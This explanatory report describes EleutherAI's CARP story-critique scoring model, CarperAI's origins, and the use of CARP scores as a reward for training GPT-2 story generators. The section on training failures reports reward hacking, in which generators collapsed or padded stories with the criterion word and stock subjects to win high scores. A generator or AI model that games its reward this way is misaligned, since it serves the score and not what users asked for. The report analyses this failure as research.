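# CARP and magiCARP: learning story preferences from written critiques

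## What CARP is, who built it and how it led to CarperAI

CARP (Contrastive Authoring and Reviewing Pairing) is a machine learning model that scores how well a written critique fits a short passage of fiction. Researchers at EleutherAI, an open research group that works mainly on language models, published the paper on it in October 2021. A year later, several of them used CARP's scores to train a story generator. By then Louis Castricato, who oversaw the original project, had founded a lab called CarperAI.

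CARP receives a story passage with one critique at a time and returns a number for each pair, which should be higher when the critique fits better. For example, suppose a two-sentence passage says that Jane wants to go to the store for cookies and that she loves oatmeal cookies. If the model works as intended, "This is boring" scores higher than "This is really exciting." *Cut the CARP* (Matiana, Smith and colleagues, 2021) includes this passage and both critiques in a prompt for a rival model, with "This is boring" marked as the right answer out of nine.

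The score measures only how well a story fits a critique that someone has already chosen, so it is not a grade. A high score is unfavorable for "This is boring", favorable for "This is really exciting", and closer to advice for "Could use more visual imagery".

CARP is closely related to language models, neural networks that predict which words are likely in a text. The most familiar language models write by predicting one word after another, but CARP instead turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. It is a bi-encoder, meaning that it uses two networks, one for passages and one for critiques. Training moves a passage's embedding closer to that of its own critique and further from those of other passages' critiques. EleutherAI describes CARP as "CLIP-like", after the OpenAI model that matches images with captions in the same way.

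Matiana and colleagues wanted a cheaper way to evaluate stories. They considered the existing automatic measures of generated text, such as ROUGE, too limited for stories and too easy to game, while the better methods all depended on paid human readers. They also noted that good evaluators had led to good generators in image generation and game-playing. A cheap score for stories could therefore also be used to train a story generator.

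### Critiques and choices as feedback

That second use belongs to a family of methods called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). EleutherAI defines it as optimization against a learned reward model, which means training a text generator to write texts that the reward model scores more highly. In the usual version, a person sees two texts that answer the same prompt and picks the better one. The reward model learns from many such choices to predict which text a person would pick. The generator then writes new texts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the generator to make high-scoring texts more likely. In 2022 that algorithm was usually Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO).

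OpenAI had made the method well known with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions. When CarperAI announced its own plans in October 2022, it cited OpenAI's finding that people preferred the output of models trained this way to that of models 100 times larger trained without human feedback.

A choice between two texts doesn't show the reader's reasons, though. A reader who picks story A over story B may have liked the dialogue, the happier ending or the shorter length, but only the choice is recorded. The reward model has to infer the reasons from thousands of other choices, if it can. In a written critique, the reader names the property at issue. "This kind of drags on" is about pace, and a model that has learned to match such remarks with passages can score a new story for pace without anyone collecting new choices about it. *Robust Preference Learning for Storytelling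 via Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (Castricato, Havrilla and colleagues, 2022) gives this as a reason to use CARP, since older methods of steering a generator needed story collections labelled for one particular property, and these are uncommon.

Unlike a choice between stories, a critique may not show which story a reader likes better. An editor who writes that a scene is sad hasn't said whether she would rather read a sad scene or a cheerful one. This report uses "criterion" for a property that someone asks a story to have, such as "fighting" or "a good main character", and "preference" for what a reader likes better. Castricato and colleagues use "preference" for both and call CARP a general-purpose preference model, so a reader of their paper has to check each time which of the two they measured.

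### The people behind the 2021 paper

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as an attempt to build a public replica of GPT-3. *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022) describes the group as operating entirely on a Discord server that anyone could join. It had no formal membership, and most of its early participants were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Projects started when a participant with a question recruited volunteers and asked for a share of the group's computing resources.

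Matiana and colleagues list what each of CARP's seven authors did. Shahbuland Matiana, the first author, implemented and trained the model. JR Smith built and cleaned the dataset of passages and critiques, and Ryan Teehan helped clean it and obscure identities. Castricato ran the evaluation, designed the prompts and oversaw the project. Stella Biderman negotiated the use of the data, advised on the experiments and led the writing. Leo Gao trained the models that CARP was compared with, and Spencer Frazier edited the paper and handled ethical oversight. Matiana, Castricato and Frazier later co-authored the 2022 reinforcement learning paper.

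### The magiCARP library

The code library, EleutherAI's *magiCARP* (2021), followed two months after the paper. EleutherAI created the repository on 19 December 2021 and last changed it on 9 September 2022. It is under EleutherAI's GitHub account, not CarperAI's. The project stayed small. By April 2023, 53 GitHub users had starred it and 11 had made copies to work on.

EleutherAI describes magiCARP in its README as a test bed for "text/text bi-encoder experiments", meaning models that embed two pieces of text, whereas CLIP embeds an image and a text. A user trains a model by running `python -m carp.pytorch.training.train` with the paths to a dataset and a configuration file. Anyone outside the project would have to supply their own dataset, because the critiques used to train CARP are not public.

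Work stopped with fine-tuning through CoOp available and preference learning still listed in the README as "coming soon". CoOp (Context Optimization) learns a better prompt for a model like CLIP, and the 2022 paper relies on it to fix CARP's flaws as a reward. EleutherAI also wrote that its current CARP work was mainly about controllable code generation rather than fiction. The README doesn't list model variants, and the only named sizes, Tiny, Base and Large, come from the 2021 paper.

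CarperAI's *Carptriever-1* (2022) is a search model: given a question, it finds the text most likely to hold the answer. Its name makes it easy to mistake for one of those variants. Its commit history begins on 6 September 2022, three days before the last change to magiCARP, and CarperAI released new weights for it on 13 October. According to its model card, its developers trained it contrastively, as CARP's did, but on the Pile, EleutherAI's large general collection of text, rather than on story critiques. They followed the recipe of an earlier search model called Contriever. Carptriever-1 did slightly worse than Contriever on a standard set of text-search tasks (an average of 34.5 against 36.0) and clearly better at finding code (60.2 against 49.4 in the easier of two tests). The card thanks Castricato for research guidance and Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable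 Diffusion, for computing power. Carptriever-1 and CARP therefore have people and a general training method in common, but results for one model are not evidence about the other.

### From CARP to CarperAI

EleutherAI, in its history of the period, dates the origin of CarperAI to the end of 2021, when Castricato had finished a research project on preference learning and was outgrowing a single Discord channel. EleutherAI does not name the project, but the timing fits CARP. Castricato noticed that nobody in open source was trying to build models like InstructGPT, and in mid-spring 2022 he set out to do it. About eight months later, CarperAI had 13 full-time staff, more than 40 volunteers and two published libraries, trlX and OpenELM.

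Castricato recalled the engineering history in a 2024 Interconnects interview, *Interviewing Louis Castricato of Synth Labs and Eleuther AI on RLHF*, two to three years after the events. He said that he had always believed in critiques and revisions, but at first only for evaluation. He tried PPO on this kind of work in 2021 and found it "not ready whatsoever". The only library available, TRL (Transformer Reinforcement Learning, by Leandro von Werra), was buggy and looked abandoned, so he and Alexander Havrilla forked it, taking a copy to develop themselves. They planned only to add support for DeepSpeed, a tool for training across many processors, and then contribute the result back. They soon concluded that a framework for other people to use needed a full rewrite. They designed it around EleutherAI's computing cluster, saw that other labs could run it on theirs, and "made Carper AI".

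Written evidence from the time supports much of this. The 2021 paper tests CARP only as an evaluator, and its plans for future work cover longer passages and broader critiques but not training a generator. But the paper also presents CARP as the first automated story evaluator that could go into "end-to-end deep learning pipelines", so somebody on the project was already thinking beyond evaluation. Castricato thought his first paper on critiques had come out about a month before a similar one from OpenAI, but said he did not actually remember.

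The rewritten library became trlX (*Transformer Reinforcement Learning X*), which CarperAI released in October 2022 and described as the first public implementation of RLHF able to train models with billions of parameters. In the README, the developers thank von Werra for TRL, "a library that initially inspired this repo", which supports Castricato's account of trlX's origin. Users supply a language model and either texts with rewards attached or a function that computes a reward. One example in the README rewards a text for the number of times the word "cats" appears in it. Any score can serve as the reward, including one from a learned model, and the README refers users to another CarperAI library, autocrit, for training such models. The paper about trlX, with Havrilla as first author and Castricato as last, appeared at the EMNLP conference in December 2023.

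Sources differ on whether CarperAI was part of EleutherAI or Stability AI. In October 2022, CarperAI announced a plan to release an open model that follows instructions. The announcement called CarperAI the newest lab within the EleutherAI collective and listed Stability AI among the organizations involved. Phang and colleagues also placed it inside EleutherAI that month, as did TechTarget's *AI groups work to tune, release large language models*, which added that Stability AI supported EleutherAI. But Habib, in a post about Humanloop's part in the plan, *Humanloop partners with Stability AI to build the first open-source InstructGPT*, called it "Carper AI, a Stability AI company". EleutherAI later listed CarperAI as one of three groups whose founders had left to start their own organizations.

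Castricato's account reconciles most of this. He recalled that CarperAI developed on EleutherAI's cluster and joined Stability AI shortly after its founding, and that he left in the summer of 2023 to return to EleutherAI. He gave no date for the move into Stability AI, but Habib's wording suggests it had happened or was under way by October 2022. The connection was still visible in April 2023, when Stability AI released the chatbot StableVicuna and thanked a CarperAI member for work on the demonstration. CARP itself no longer seems prominent. CarperAI's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, lists its interests as RLHF and code generation, and as of June 2026 none of its ten most recently updated models was a version of CARP.

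The paper that used CARP's scores as a reward also came out in October 2022 and was revised in December. Castricato and Havrilla are joint first authors, listed alphabetically. They and the third author, Matiana, all gave CarperAI as an affiliation, alongside Brown University for Castricato, Georgia Tech for Havrilla and the University of Waterloo for Matiana. Their co-authors included Michael Pieler of EleutherAI and four researchers at Georgia Tech, among them Frazier and Mark Riedl. Riedl's group had already used reinforcement learning to steer generated stories towards a given ending. Frazier, who had been on the CARP team from the start, had also worked with Riedl on using a classifier of social norms to train a language model to describe less norm-breaking behaviour.

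In a footnote, Castricato and colleagues credit TRL, a library older than trlX, for the paper's reinforcement learning, although the paper's authors and month might suggest that it was the first showpiece for trlX. The story generator they trained was a version of GPT-2 with 750 million parameters, which is small by the standards of trlX. They report that training took around an hour on a single processor.

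## How CARP scores a passage against a critique, and how that was tested

CARP learned to score stories from comments that readers had attached to particular passages of unpublished fiction. Matiana and colleagues could find no existing collection of such comments, so they built one, the Story-Critique Dataset. It has 1,378,696 passage-critique pairs from more than 80,000 stories, or about 17 critiques per story.

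The story writers did not want anyone to publish their full texts or trace the texts back to them, and the hosts of the data wanted to stay anonymous. The CARP team therefore left control of the dataset with the hosts and planned to offer researchers access through an anonymous email address. A year later, Castricato and colleagues wrote that licensing problems still prevented the dataset's public release, so outsiders can't examine the critiques.

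### Preparing the critiques

A model can match critiques with passages by their shared words, such as a line the critique quotes or a character's name, without learning anything about criticism. Matiana and colleagues removed both kinds of clue before training.

To mask quotations, the team's program ignored capitals and punctuation and looked for the longest sequence of words shared by the passage and the critique. If the sequence had at least four words, the program replaced it in the critique with a placeholder. The program didn't rely on quotation marks because critics often quote without them and also put their own suggested rewrites inside them. The four-word minimum kept common phrases from being replaced. For names, the team used language software to find proper nouns and replace them with numbered generic ones, such as "John0" and "Sam1", which also protected the authors' privacy.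 The team checked 200 replacements by hand and found no missed names. Shorter overlaps could still remain. For example, a critique that mentions "the lighthouse" shares a word with a passage about a lighthouse.

The team also dropped about 75,000 pairs in which either text had fewer than eight characters, mostly comments like "lol" or "good". They reported that this was 5.5% of the dataset, which suggests that about 1.3 million pairs remained.

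To find out how useful the critiques were, Matiana and colleagues compared them with reader responses in Writing Prompts, a dataset of stories written to short prompts. An automatic classifier labelled 67% of the Writing Prompts responses positive, but only 32% of the Story-Critique ones. The negative critiques in Story-Critique were on average twice as long as the positive ones. They were also more polite than the negative responses in Writing Prompts. A second classifier flagged 15% of them as possibly toxic and 3% as possibly insulting, compared with 38% and 17% in Writing Prompts. The researchers concluded that the negative critiques were more informative. Length is only a rough sign of that, but the figures do show that CARP learned from readers who usually comment because something is wrong.

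### From two texts to one number

CARP has one encoder for the passage and another for the critique. Both start as copies of RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in missing words. RoBERTa splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a list of numbers for each token. CARP adds these lists together, normalizes the sum and passes it through one more layer, which outputs an embedding of 2,048 numbers. The passage encoder processes at most 512 tokens.

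The score is the cosine similarity of the passage's and critique's embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and -1 if they are opposite. When the team used CARP to judge stories, they had another model paraphrase each critique four ways and averaged the similarities, so that the score depended less on the exact wording.

The design closely follows CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP from scratch on 400 million pairs, about 290 times as many as CARP had, in batches of 32,768 pairs compared with CARP's 2,048. CARP could work with less partly because RoBERTa was already trained on English text.

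Within a batch, every passage has one true critique, and the critiques of all the other passages serve as wrong answers. The training loss is a measure of error that the model learns to reduce. Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*, write it out for CLIP. With passages in place of images, it is

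$$L = -\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ln\frac{e^{\alpha s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\alpha s_{ij}}}+\ln\frac{e^{\alpha s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\alpha s_{ji}}}\right]$$

Here *n* is the number of pairs in the batch and *s<sub>ij</sub>* is the cosine similarity between passage *i* and critique *j*. The first fraction is the probability the model assigns to the true critique for passage *i*, and the second is the probability it assigns to the true passage for a given critique. The multiplier *α* sets how much a small difference in similarity affects these probabilities. Uesaka and colleagues instead divide the similarity by a temperature, which equals 1/*α*, while Matiana and colleagues call *α* itself the temperature. CARP learns *α* during training, within limits that appear to be 0.01 and 100.

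Take an invented batch of three pairs, with *α* = 10. Each passage's own critique is on the diagonal.

| | "Great pace" | "Show, don't tell" | "The reason isn't clear" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rooftop chase | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "Tom was angry with his brother" | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| "Ana was sad to leave home" | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Along the rows, the true critiques get probabilities of 0.96, 0.79 and 0.26. Down the columns, the true passages get 0.94, 0.49 and 0.67. The average of the six negative logarithms is 0.47, compared with 1.10 for a model that guesses evenly. The largest share of the error comes from the last row, where "Show, don't tell" scores higher than the true critique of Ana's passage. The next training step will therefore push the embeddings of "Show, don't tell" and Ana's passage apart.

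Matiana and colleagues trained three sizes of CARP and reported how well each matched pairs that they had held out of training.

| Model | Parameters | Loss on held-out pairs | Accuracy on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARP-Tiny | 58 million | 5.06 | 0.142 |
| CARP-Base | 252 million | 4.76 | 0.148 |
| CARP-Large | 715 million | 4.51 | 0.176 |

These figures are from 1,400 training steps, or roughly two passes through the data. The held-out set had 1,000 pairs, but the paper doesn't give the number of critiques each passage had to choose from. If it was all 1,000, random guessing would succeed 0.1% of the time, far below 17.6%. Guessing evenly among the critiques gives a loss equal to the natural logarithm of their number, so a loss of 5.06 is better than guessing only if there were about 160 critiques or more. Chance was therefore probably between 0.1% and 0.6%.

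So CARP had learned a real connection between critiques and passages. It is less certain how far this carries over to new stories, because the team describe holding out individual passage-critique pairs rather than whole stories. With 17 critiques per story, the training data may well have included other critiques of the stories used for testing.

### What a high score means

To pick the true critique out of a batch, a model shouldn't simply choose the likeliest remark. Some remarks are common everywhere, so they turn up often among the wrong answers too. The best guess is the critique whose probability has risen most, as a ratio, now that the passage is known. Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, showed that a model which minimizes this kind of loss estimates exactly that ratio. For CARP, the ideal result would be

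$$\alpha s(\text{passage}, \text{critique}) = \ln\frac{p(\text{critique}\mid\text{passage})}{p(\text{critique})} + \text{constant}$$

Suppose a critique makes up 2% of all comments but 8% of the comments on passages like the one being scored. Its log ratio is ln(8/2), or 1.39. Another critique makes up 10% of all comments and 15% of those on similar passages, so its log ratio is ln(15/10), or 0.41. CARP should rank the first critique higher, although a reader of the passage is almost twice as likely to write the second.

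Van den Oord and colleagues analyzed a one-way loss, like the row half of CARP's. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* that such a loss leaves an arbitrary factor for each context. If CARP used only this loss, each passage would have its own factor, and scores for different stories would not be comparable. Uesaka and colleagues restate a proof that the two-way loss leaves only a single constant. CARP needs this property because training a story generator on its scores requires comparing many stories against one critique.

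A real model only approximates the ideal. Uesaka and colleagues also show that embeddings of limited length cannot reproduce all the ratios in a large and varied dataset. The raw cosine is a scaled-down version of the log ratio, because training multiplies the cosine by *α*. If *α* were 100, the 0.98 gap between the two invented critiques would shrink to about 0.01. Castricato and colleagues later found that CARP gave many middling scores, which made it a weak reward.

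The score therefore measures association. It is high when a passage makes the dataset's editors unusually likely to make a particular remark. It comes closest to measuring approval when the critique is a smiley face. Editors often added one when they liked a passage, and Matiana and colleagues suggest using emoticons to make CARP a sentiment classifier. They also noticed that editors tended to open a critique with an ellipsis or a quotation when they had a problem with the wording, so those openings work as a test for clumsy sentences. CARP learned both habits from this group of editors, and another group might not share them.

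### Critiques that fit many passages

"Show, don't tell" is reasonable advice for Ana's passage in the invented batch, but the loss treats that pairing as a mistake because the critique was written about Tom's passage. Balmaseda, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Global False Negatives On the Fly for Self-supervised Contrastive Learning*, call this a false negative, a pair that is similar in meaning but that training pushes apart. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) warns that false negatives are likely in large batches or narrow domains. CARP was trained with fairly large batches in a single domain, and Castricato and colleagues found that stories in the dataset commonly fit several kinds of critique.

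If one critique in a hundred were some version of "Show, don't tell", a batch of 2,048 would contain about 20 of them. Even a perfect model could only guess which of the 20 belonged to which passage, and would be right about one time in 20. CARP's accuracy of 0.176 may therefore understate how often it picks a critique that fits.

Medical imaging has the same problem, since one sentence in a report can be true of many patients' chest X-rays. *SentZero* (2026) handles this with a second loss that pulls the relevant regions of an X-ray towards every sentence that also applies to it. Matiana and colleagues describe no such correction for CARP.

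False negatives are consistent with the formula, however, because they produce the division by p(critique). The more passages a remark fits, the more often training pushes it away from passages it fits. A remark that applies equally to every story ends up with a log ratio of zero, even if it is true. "Show, don't tell" could be the most useful thing to say about a passage and still rank below a rarer remark. Matiana and colleagues recommend using "Show, don't tell" sparingly for a different reason, which is that an editor often needs to know the rest of the story first.

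### The 2021 test with readers

To compare CARP with human judgment, the team recruited 200 college-educated native English speakers through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Each person read three of seven stories and chose which of nine critiques applied. The nine were the same for every story and included "This is too cheery", "This ending feels abrupt" and "This kind of drags on". The instructions encouraged people to choose at least two, and they chose 3.2 on average. They did not have to say which story they liked better, unlike in later tests such as *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026), which has 2,480 test pairs of stories.

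The stories came from colleagues who did not know CARP and are only three to six sentences long. Four of the seven contain an obvious contradiction. In one, a woman drives to the beach in a sports car and climbs off a motorcycle when she arrives. In another, John walks through light snow in the sweltering heat of summer. A careful reader would surely mention the contradiction first, but none of the nine critiques is about consistency.

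The team compared CARP with three versions of GPT-J-6B, a language model with about eight times as many parameters as CARP-Large. They fine-tuned the first version on the Story-Critique Dataset, prompted the second with two sample critiques, and gave the third a multiple-choice quiz. For all three, a critique's score was the probability GPT-J assigned to it, adjusted for length. All three sizes of CARP matched the readers' choices more closely than the GPT-J versions did, and the larger sizes did better. Matiana and colleagues report a similarity to the readers of up to 0.9.

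The fine-tuned GPT-J did worst, even though it had trained on the same critiques as CARP. When the team had it write its own critiques of seven passages, three included the sentence "I think you can cut this", including the one about the woman with the sports car. CARP may have done better partly because its training discounts stock remarks, whereas a model that learns which remarks are likely will tend to favor them. But the readers' votes also measure how often people choose a remark, without adjusting for how common it is in general. Readers could choose "This is a bit too short" for all seven of these tiny stories, while CARP would have little reason to rank it highly for any of them.

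The team turned the readers' votes for a story into nine shares adding up to 1, one for each critique, did the same with CARP's scores, and took the cosine similarity of the two lists. The resulting figure of 0.9 is hard to interpret because lists of positive numbers tend to be fairly similar by this measure. For example, if the readers' shares were 0.3, 0.2, three of 0.1 and four of 0.05, a model that gave every critique an equal share regardless of the story would score 0.81.

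CARP's shares were probably close to even, because the team computed them from raw cosines, which tend to lie close together. If the cosines for the nine critiques ran from 0.1 to 0.4, a model that ranked the critiques correctly would score 0.86 against the same invented readers, and a model with the same cosines in reverse order would score 0.77.

The readers' shares are also hard to interpret because the paper doesn't say whether the team calculated them from vote counts or proportions. The team used softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each number and divides each result by their total, so the shares depend heavily on the scale of the numbers. About 86 people read each story, so with counts, a lead of a few votes would give one critique nearly the whole share, and the even guess would score only about 0.33. With proportions like those in the example, the shares would be almost equal,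 and the even guess would score above 0.99. A similarity of 0.9 would therefore be excellent if the team used counts, but worse than the even guess if it used proportions.

The comparison with GPT-J is less affected, since every model was tested against the same readers' votes. But a model still does better if its scores are as spread out as those votes, which is unrelated to choosing the right critique. The team's other measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two lists, has the same weakness. Comparing rankings would have avoided it. A baseline that predicted the readers' average votes for every story would also have helped, by showing whether CARP responded to the individual story at all.

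Two hundred readers are enough to estimate the votes on each story, but a claim about fiction in general depends on the number of stories, and the test has only seven. If CARP and a baseline were equally good, CARP would still win on all seven about once in 128 tries and on at least six about once in 16. The paper summarizes the results in box plots and doesn't list the wins by story. It is fair to conclude that CARP agreed with readers better than these three uses of GPT-J did, on these short passages and with these nine remarks. Seven stories are too few to support the abstract's claim of a "strong correlation" with human evaluation.

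Larger CARP models did better both in the readers' test and at matching held-out pairs, which makes a lucky result somewhat less likely, but the evidence is still thin. With 1,000 held-out pairs, each accuracy has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so Tiny and Base are effectively tied at 0.142 and 0.148, although the loss falls steadily from one size to the next. Matiana and colleagues describe the gain in the readers' test as linear or better, but three models are weak evidence for such a trend. Larger models seem to match critiques with passages more accurately, but that doesn't show that the critiques reflect what readers enjoy.

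## Training a story generator on CARP scores: what failed and how it was repaired

Castricato and colleagues wanted a generator that could write stories meeting a given criterion, such as containing a fight or having a kind main character. They first fine-tuned GPT-2 on ROCStories, a collection of 100,000 five-sentence stories about everyday events, to write short, simple stories on no particular subject. They then used CARP's scores to train a separate copy of this model for each criterion.

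### The training loop

The team kept 5% of ROCStories out of the first stage to supply openings for the second. One round of training goes as follows:

1. The program picks a held-out story at random and gives its first few tokens to the generator. The number is five in the paper's main text but 14 in the settings listed in its appendix.
2. The generator continues the story for up to 60 tokens.
3. CARP scores the continuation against the criterion.
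4. The program subtracts a KL penalty, which grows as the generator drifts away from the original model.
5. PPO makes the tokens of better-than-expected continuations more likely and those of worse ones less likely. It stops pushing on a token once its probability has moved by 20% in that round.

Only the last two layers of GPT-2 could change, because the team got the best results that way. The quantity that training tries to raise is

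$$R = s(y,c) - \beta \sum_{t}\ln\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here *x* is the opening, *y* the continuation, *c* the criterion and *s* CARP's cosine similarity. *π* is the probability the generator now gives each token, and *π*<sub>0</sub> is the probability the original model would have given it. The sum is the drift, measured in nats, the units of the natural logarithm. A drift of 0.1 nats means the continuation has become about 11% more likely than it was under the original model. The coefficient *β* sets how strongly drift is penalized. Without this penalty, the generator could produce unreadable text that CARP happened to score highly.

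Weights & Biases' *Transformer Reinforcement Learning*, a report on the TRL library that the team used, gives the same formula and explains that TRL adjusts *β* during training to reach a target drift. The 2022 paper gives only one set of settings, for an "evil" generator trained with the repaired version of CARP. *β* starts at 0.2, and the target drift is 50 nats. The target is 6 in Hugging Face's *Tune GPT2 to generate positive reviews*, a TRL example with many of the same settings, but the continuations there are only 4 to 15 tokens long, so the allowed drift per token is similar.

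According to the paper, training ran for 20,000 steps, with 64 continuations per step. That would be 1.28 million continuations, which seems too many for the reported hour on one processor. The Hugging Face example also sets steps to 20,000, but its code divides that number by the batch size, so the setting counts continuations rather than updates. If the CARP team's code did the same, each generator learned from about 20,000 continuations in roughly 313 updates.

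### Two kinds of failure

The first runs failed in two ways. In some, the generator exploited the reward by finding texts that CARP scored highly whether or not a user would want them, and its output collapsed. In others, it learned nothing. Castricato and colleagues blame CARP's many middling scores, which made it hard for PPO to distinguish good continuations from bad ones. Which failure occurred depended on how sensitive CARP was to the criterion, so the generator overfitted to some criteria and failed to learn others.

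Learning can stop when scores are middling. To use invented numbers, if the generator could raise its cosine by 0.02 by drifting 0.1 nats, a *β* of 0.2 would make the penalty 0.02 as well, cancelling the gain. The generator that does best on this formula multiplies the odds of a higher-scoring continuation over a lower-scoring one by *e* to the power of (score gap ÷ *β*). A gap of 0.02 gives a factor of 1.1, and even a gap of 0.3 gives only 4.5.

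Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, later proved a more general version of this point. If a reward model gives similar scores to most of the texts that a generator is likely to write, training is slow, however accurately the model ranks them. The minimum training time grows with the inverse cube root of the variance of the scores, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum ten times longer. In a test on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, they shrank the gaps between the ground-truth reward's scores without changing the ranking. The language model improved more slowly with this perfectly accurate reward than with less accurate rewards whose scores varied more.

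The variance depends on both the generator and the reward model. For example, a GPT-2 trained on everyday stories may almost never write about religion. CARP would then have few religious stories to reward, even if it could recognize them perfectly. This might partly explain why only some criteria failed.

Middling scores explain exploitation less well. Razin and colleagues link exploitation to inaccuracy in the reward model. If the model ranks texts wrongly, training can raise the score while making the texts worse. Spreading the scores out should therefore help when a generator learns nothing, but preventing exploitation requires a more accurate reward model. According to Castricato and colleagues, CARP often confused extreme violence with humor in the preliminary experiments, so a generator rewarded for funny stories might have produced violent ones instead.

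The software may also have contributed to the failures. Castricato told Interconnects in 2024 that PPO works well on text only with very good early stopping, and described launching 300 runs and killing 99% of them. The 2022 paper doesn't mention selecting runs this way. Weights & Biases also note that PPO had exploited quirks in the text-generation code that TRL relied on, a problem unrelated to the reward model. The paper includes no training curves or count of failed runs, so it is hard to tell how much each cause contributed.

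### Signs of exploitation in the stories

The paper's appendix includes stories from generators trained on default CARP, the original model without further tuning. Of the five stories for "evil", one opens with "This story was about an evil clown" and another with "This story was about an evil man". A third uses the word four times, as in "then one day evil dragged itself to a town". Naming the criterion is an easy way to make a story resemble a critique about it, but a reader who asks for an evil character probably wants to see the character do something evil.

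The ten stories for "good" show a different pattern. Four feature a homeless man and a fifth mentions a homeless shelter. In some of them a character gives the man food, money or a place to stay, but in another he loses his coat and dies. The generator seems to have learned to repeat a subject that CARP associated with goodness, whether or not anyone in the story behaved well.

This reading is based on 15 samples. Castricato and colleagues don't say which runs they considered collapsed, and the appendix doesn't mark where each opening ends, so the words "This story was about an" may have come from the program. The homeless men are harder to explain that way, because their stories begin quite differently from one another.

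"Good" and "evil" were also unfair tests of default CARP, since the Story-Critique Dataset has no critiques about the morals of characters. An editor who writes "good" is probably praising the writing.

### Sorting critiques into topics

To repair the reward, Castricato and colleagues replaced the written criterion with a small set of categories and retrained CARP to separate them more sharply. The dataset had no category labels, so they made pseudo-labels by clustering CARP's embeddings of the critiques.

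They first used UMAP, which tries to keep neighboring points together, to reduce each embedding from 2,048 numbers to two. They then ran HDBSCAN, which groups densely packed points and labels scattered ones as noise. It found 91 clusters but labeled half of the critiques as noise. They chose two dimensions because that setting left the fewest critiques unclustered.

The team then read several critiques from each cluster and wrote a caption for it. They dropped clusters with no clear theme and merged those that shared one, such as two neighboring clusters about humor. More than 50 captions remained. Some were subjects, such as "horses" or "trains and tracks", and others were faults, such as "info-dump" or "clunky/confusing word usage". The team picked six captions that were dissimilar and far apart: family, music, accidents, religion, imagery and fighting.

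For each chosen cluster, the researchers averaged the original 2,048-number embeddings to get a centroid. They compared other critiques with the six centroids and discarded any whose similarity was less than twice the dataset's average. They gave each remaining critique the label of its nearest centroid, and gave the same label to the passage it was about. A passage is therefore labeled "music" because an editor's comment on it resembled other comments about music, without anyone checking the passage itself.

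The team used 1,000 examples of each topic. Without equal numbers, the model overfitted to the common topics and gave weak scores for the rare ones.

### CARP CoOp

The retrained model, CARP CoOp, still has to compare a passage with something, but a category has no critique text, so the model learns a substitute for each category. It uses an existing technique, CoOp, which places a learned embedding for the category in the middle of a sequence of other learned embeddings that all the categories share. The critique encoder processes this sequence as if it were a sentence, although it needn't correspond to real words. Training started from the original CARP, which is probably why a few thousand examples were enough.

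The paper describes this training in two ways. In the main text, the target is a soft label, which divides each example among the six topics according to its similarity to their centroids. Training reduces the KL divergence between the model's division and this target. Castricato and colleagues chose soft labels to allow for stories that fit more than one topic. In the appendix, each passage has a single hard label, and training raises the probability the model gives that label. A passage about a brawl at a wedding might be 60% fighting and 40% family under the first method but entirely fighting under the second. The paper doesn't specify which method produced the models it tested.

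In either case, the new reward is the logarithm of the probability that CARP CoOp gives to the requested topic. If a continuation fits all six topics equally, its reward is ln(1/6), or -1.79. If the requested topic is "fighting" and CARP CoOp gives it a probability of 90%, the reward is ln(0.9), or -0.11. The gain is about 1.69, compared with 0.02 in the earlier example. With *β* at 0.2, that gain would offset the penalty for 8.4 nats of drift, enough to make a continuation about 4,600 times as likely as before.

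The logarithm may also make the reward harder to exploit. Once a story is clearly about fighting, going from 90% to complete certainty adds only 0.11 to the reward, so the generator gains less by exaggerating further.

These figures assume that CARP CoOp can reach 90%. It couldn't if a plain softmax converted raw cosines into probabilities, because even a cosine of 1 for one topic and -1 for the other five would give the first only 60%. The cosines would have to be multiplied first, as in the original CARP's training, and the paper doesn't give a multiplier for this step. The paper also doesn't test the simplest alternative, keeping default CARP and multiplying its scores by a constant. That test would show how much of the improvement came from larger rewards and how much from the new categories.

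In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) still list collapse and reward hacking among the main obstacles to training story generators this way. They also push rewards apart, but they do it by comparing stories. Their program picks one of several continuations of the same story as a reference, and a judge model gives each of the others +1 if it is better and -1 if it is worse. Every comparison has a winner, so the generator can't get stuck with middling scores. When people compared its stories with those of a generator trained on an ordinary numerical reward, they preferred its stories 66.8% of the time and the other generator's 20.9% of the time. The judge also agreed with screenwriters more often than the numerical reward model did (68.3% against 54.1%), so the wider spread of rewards may not explain the result.

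### Good, neutral and evil characters

The six topics came from comments in CARP's training data. To test whether the method could handle something new, Castricato and colleagues trained a second model, Alignment CARP CoOp, to classify the main character as good, neutral or evil. The three labels simplify the "alignments" of role-playing games such as Dungeons & Dragons.

The material came from Moral Stories, a dataset of 12,000 short narratives. Each has a situation, a moral action, an immoral action and the consequences of each action. The team prompted GPT-J-6B with random combinations of these parts to write story segments. GPT-J then classified the main character of each segment, which produced 17,157 story-label pairs. Training again used 1,000 examples per label.

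GPT-J both wrote the stories and labelled them, and the paper mentions no human check of the labels. The moral and immoral categories can build on the moral and immoral actions in Moral Stories, but that dataset has nothing labelled "neutral", so the neutral category depends entirely on GPT-J's judgment.

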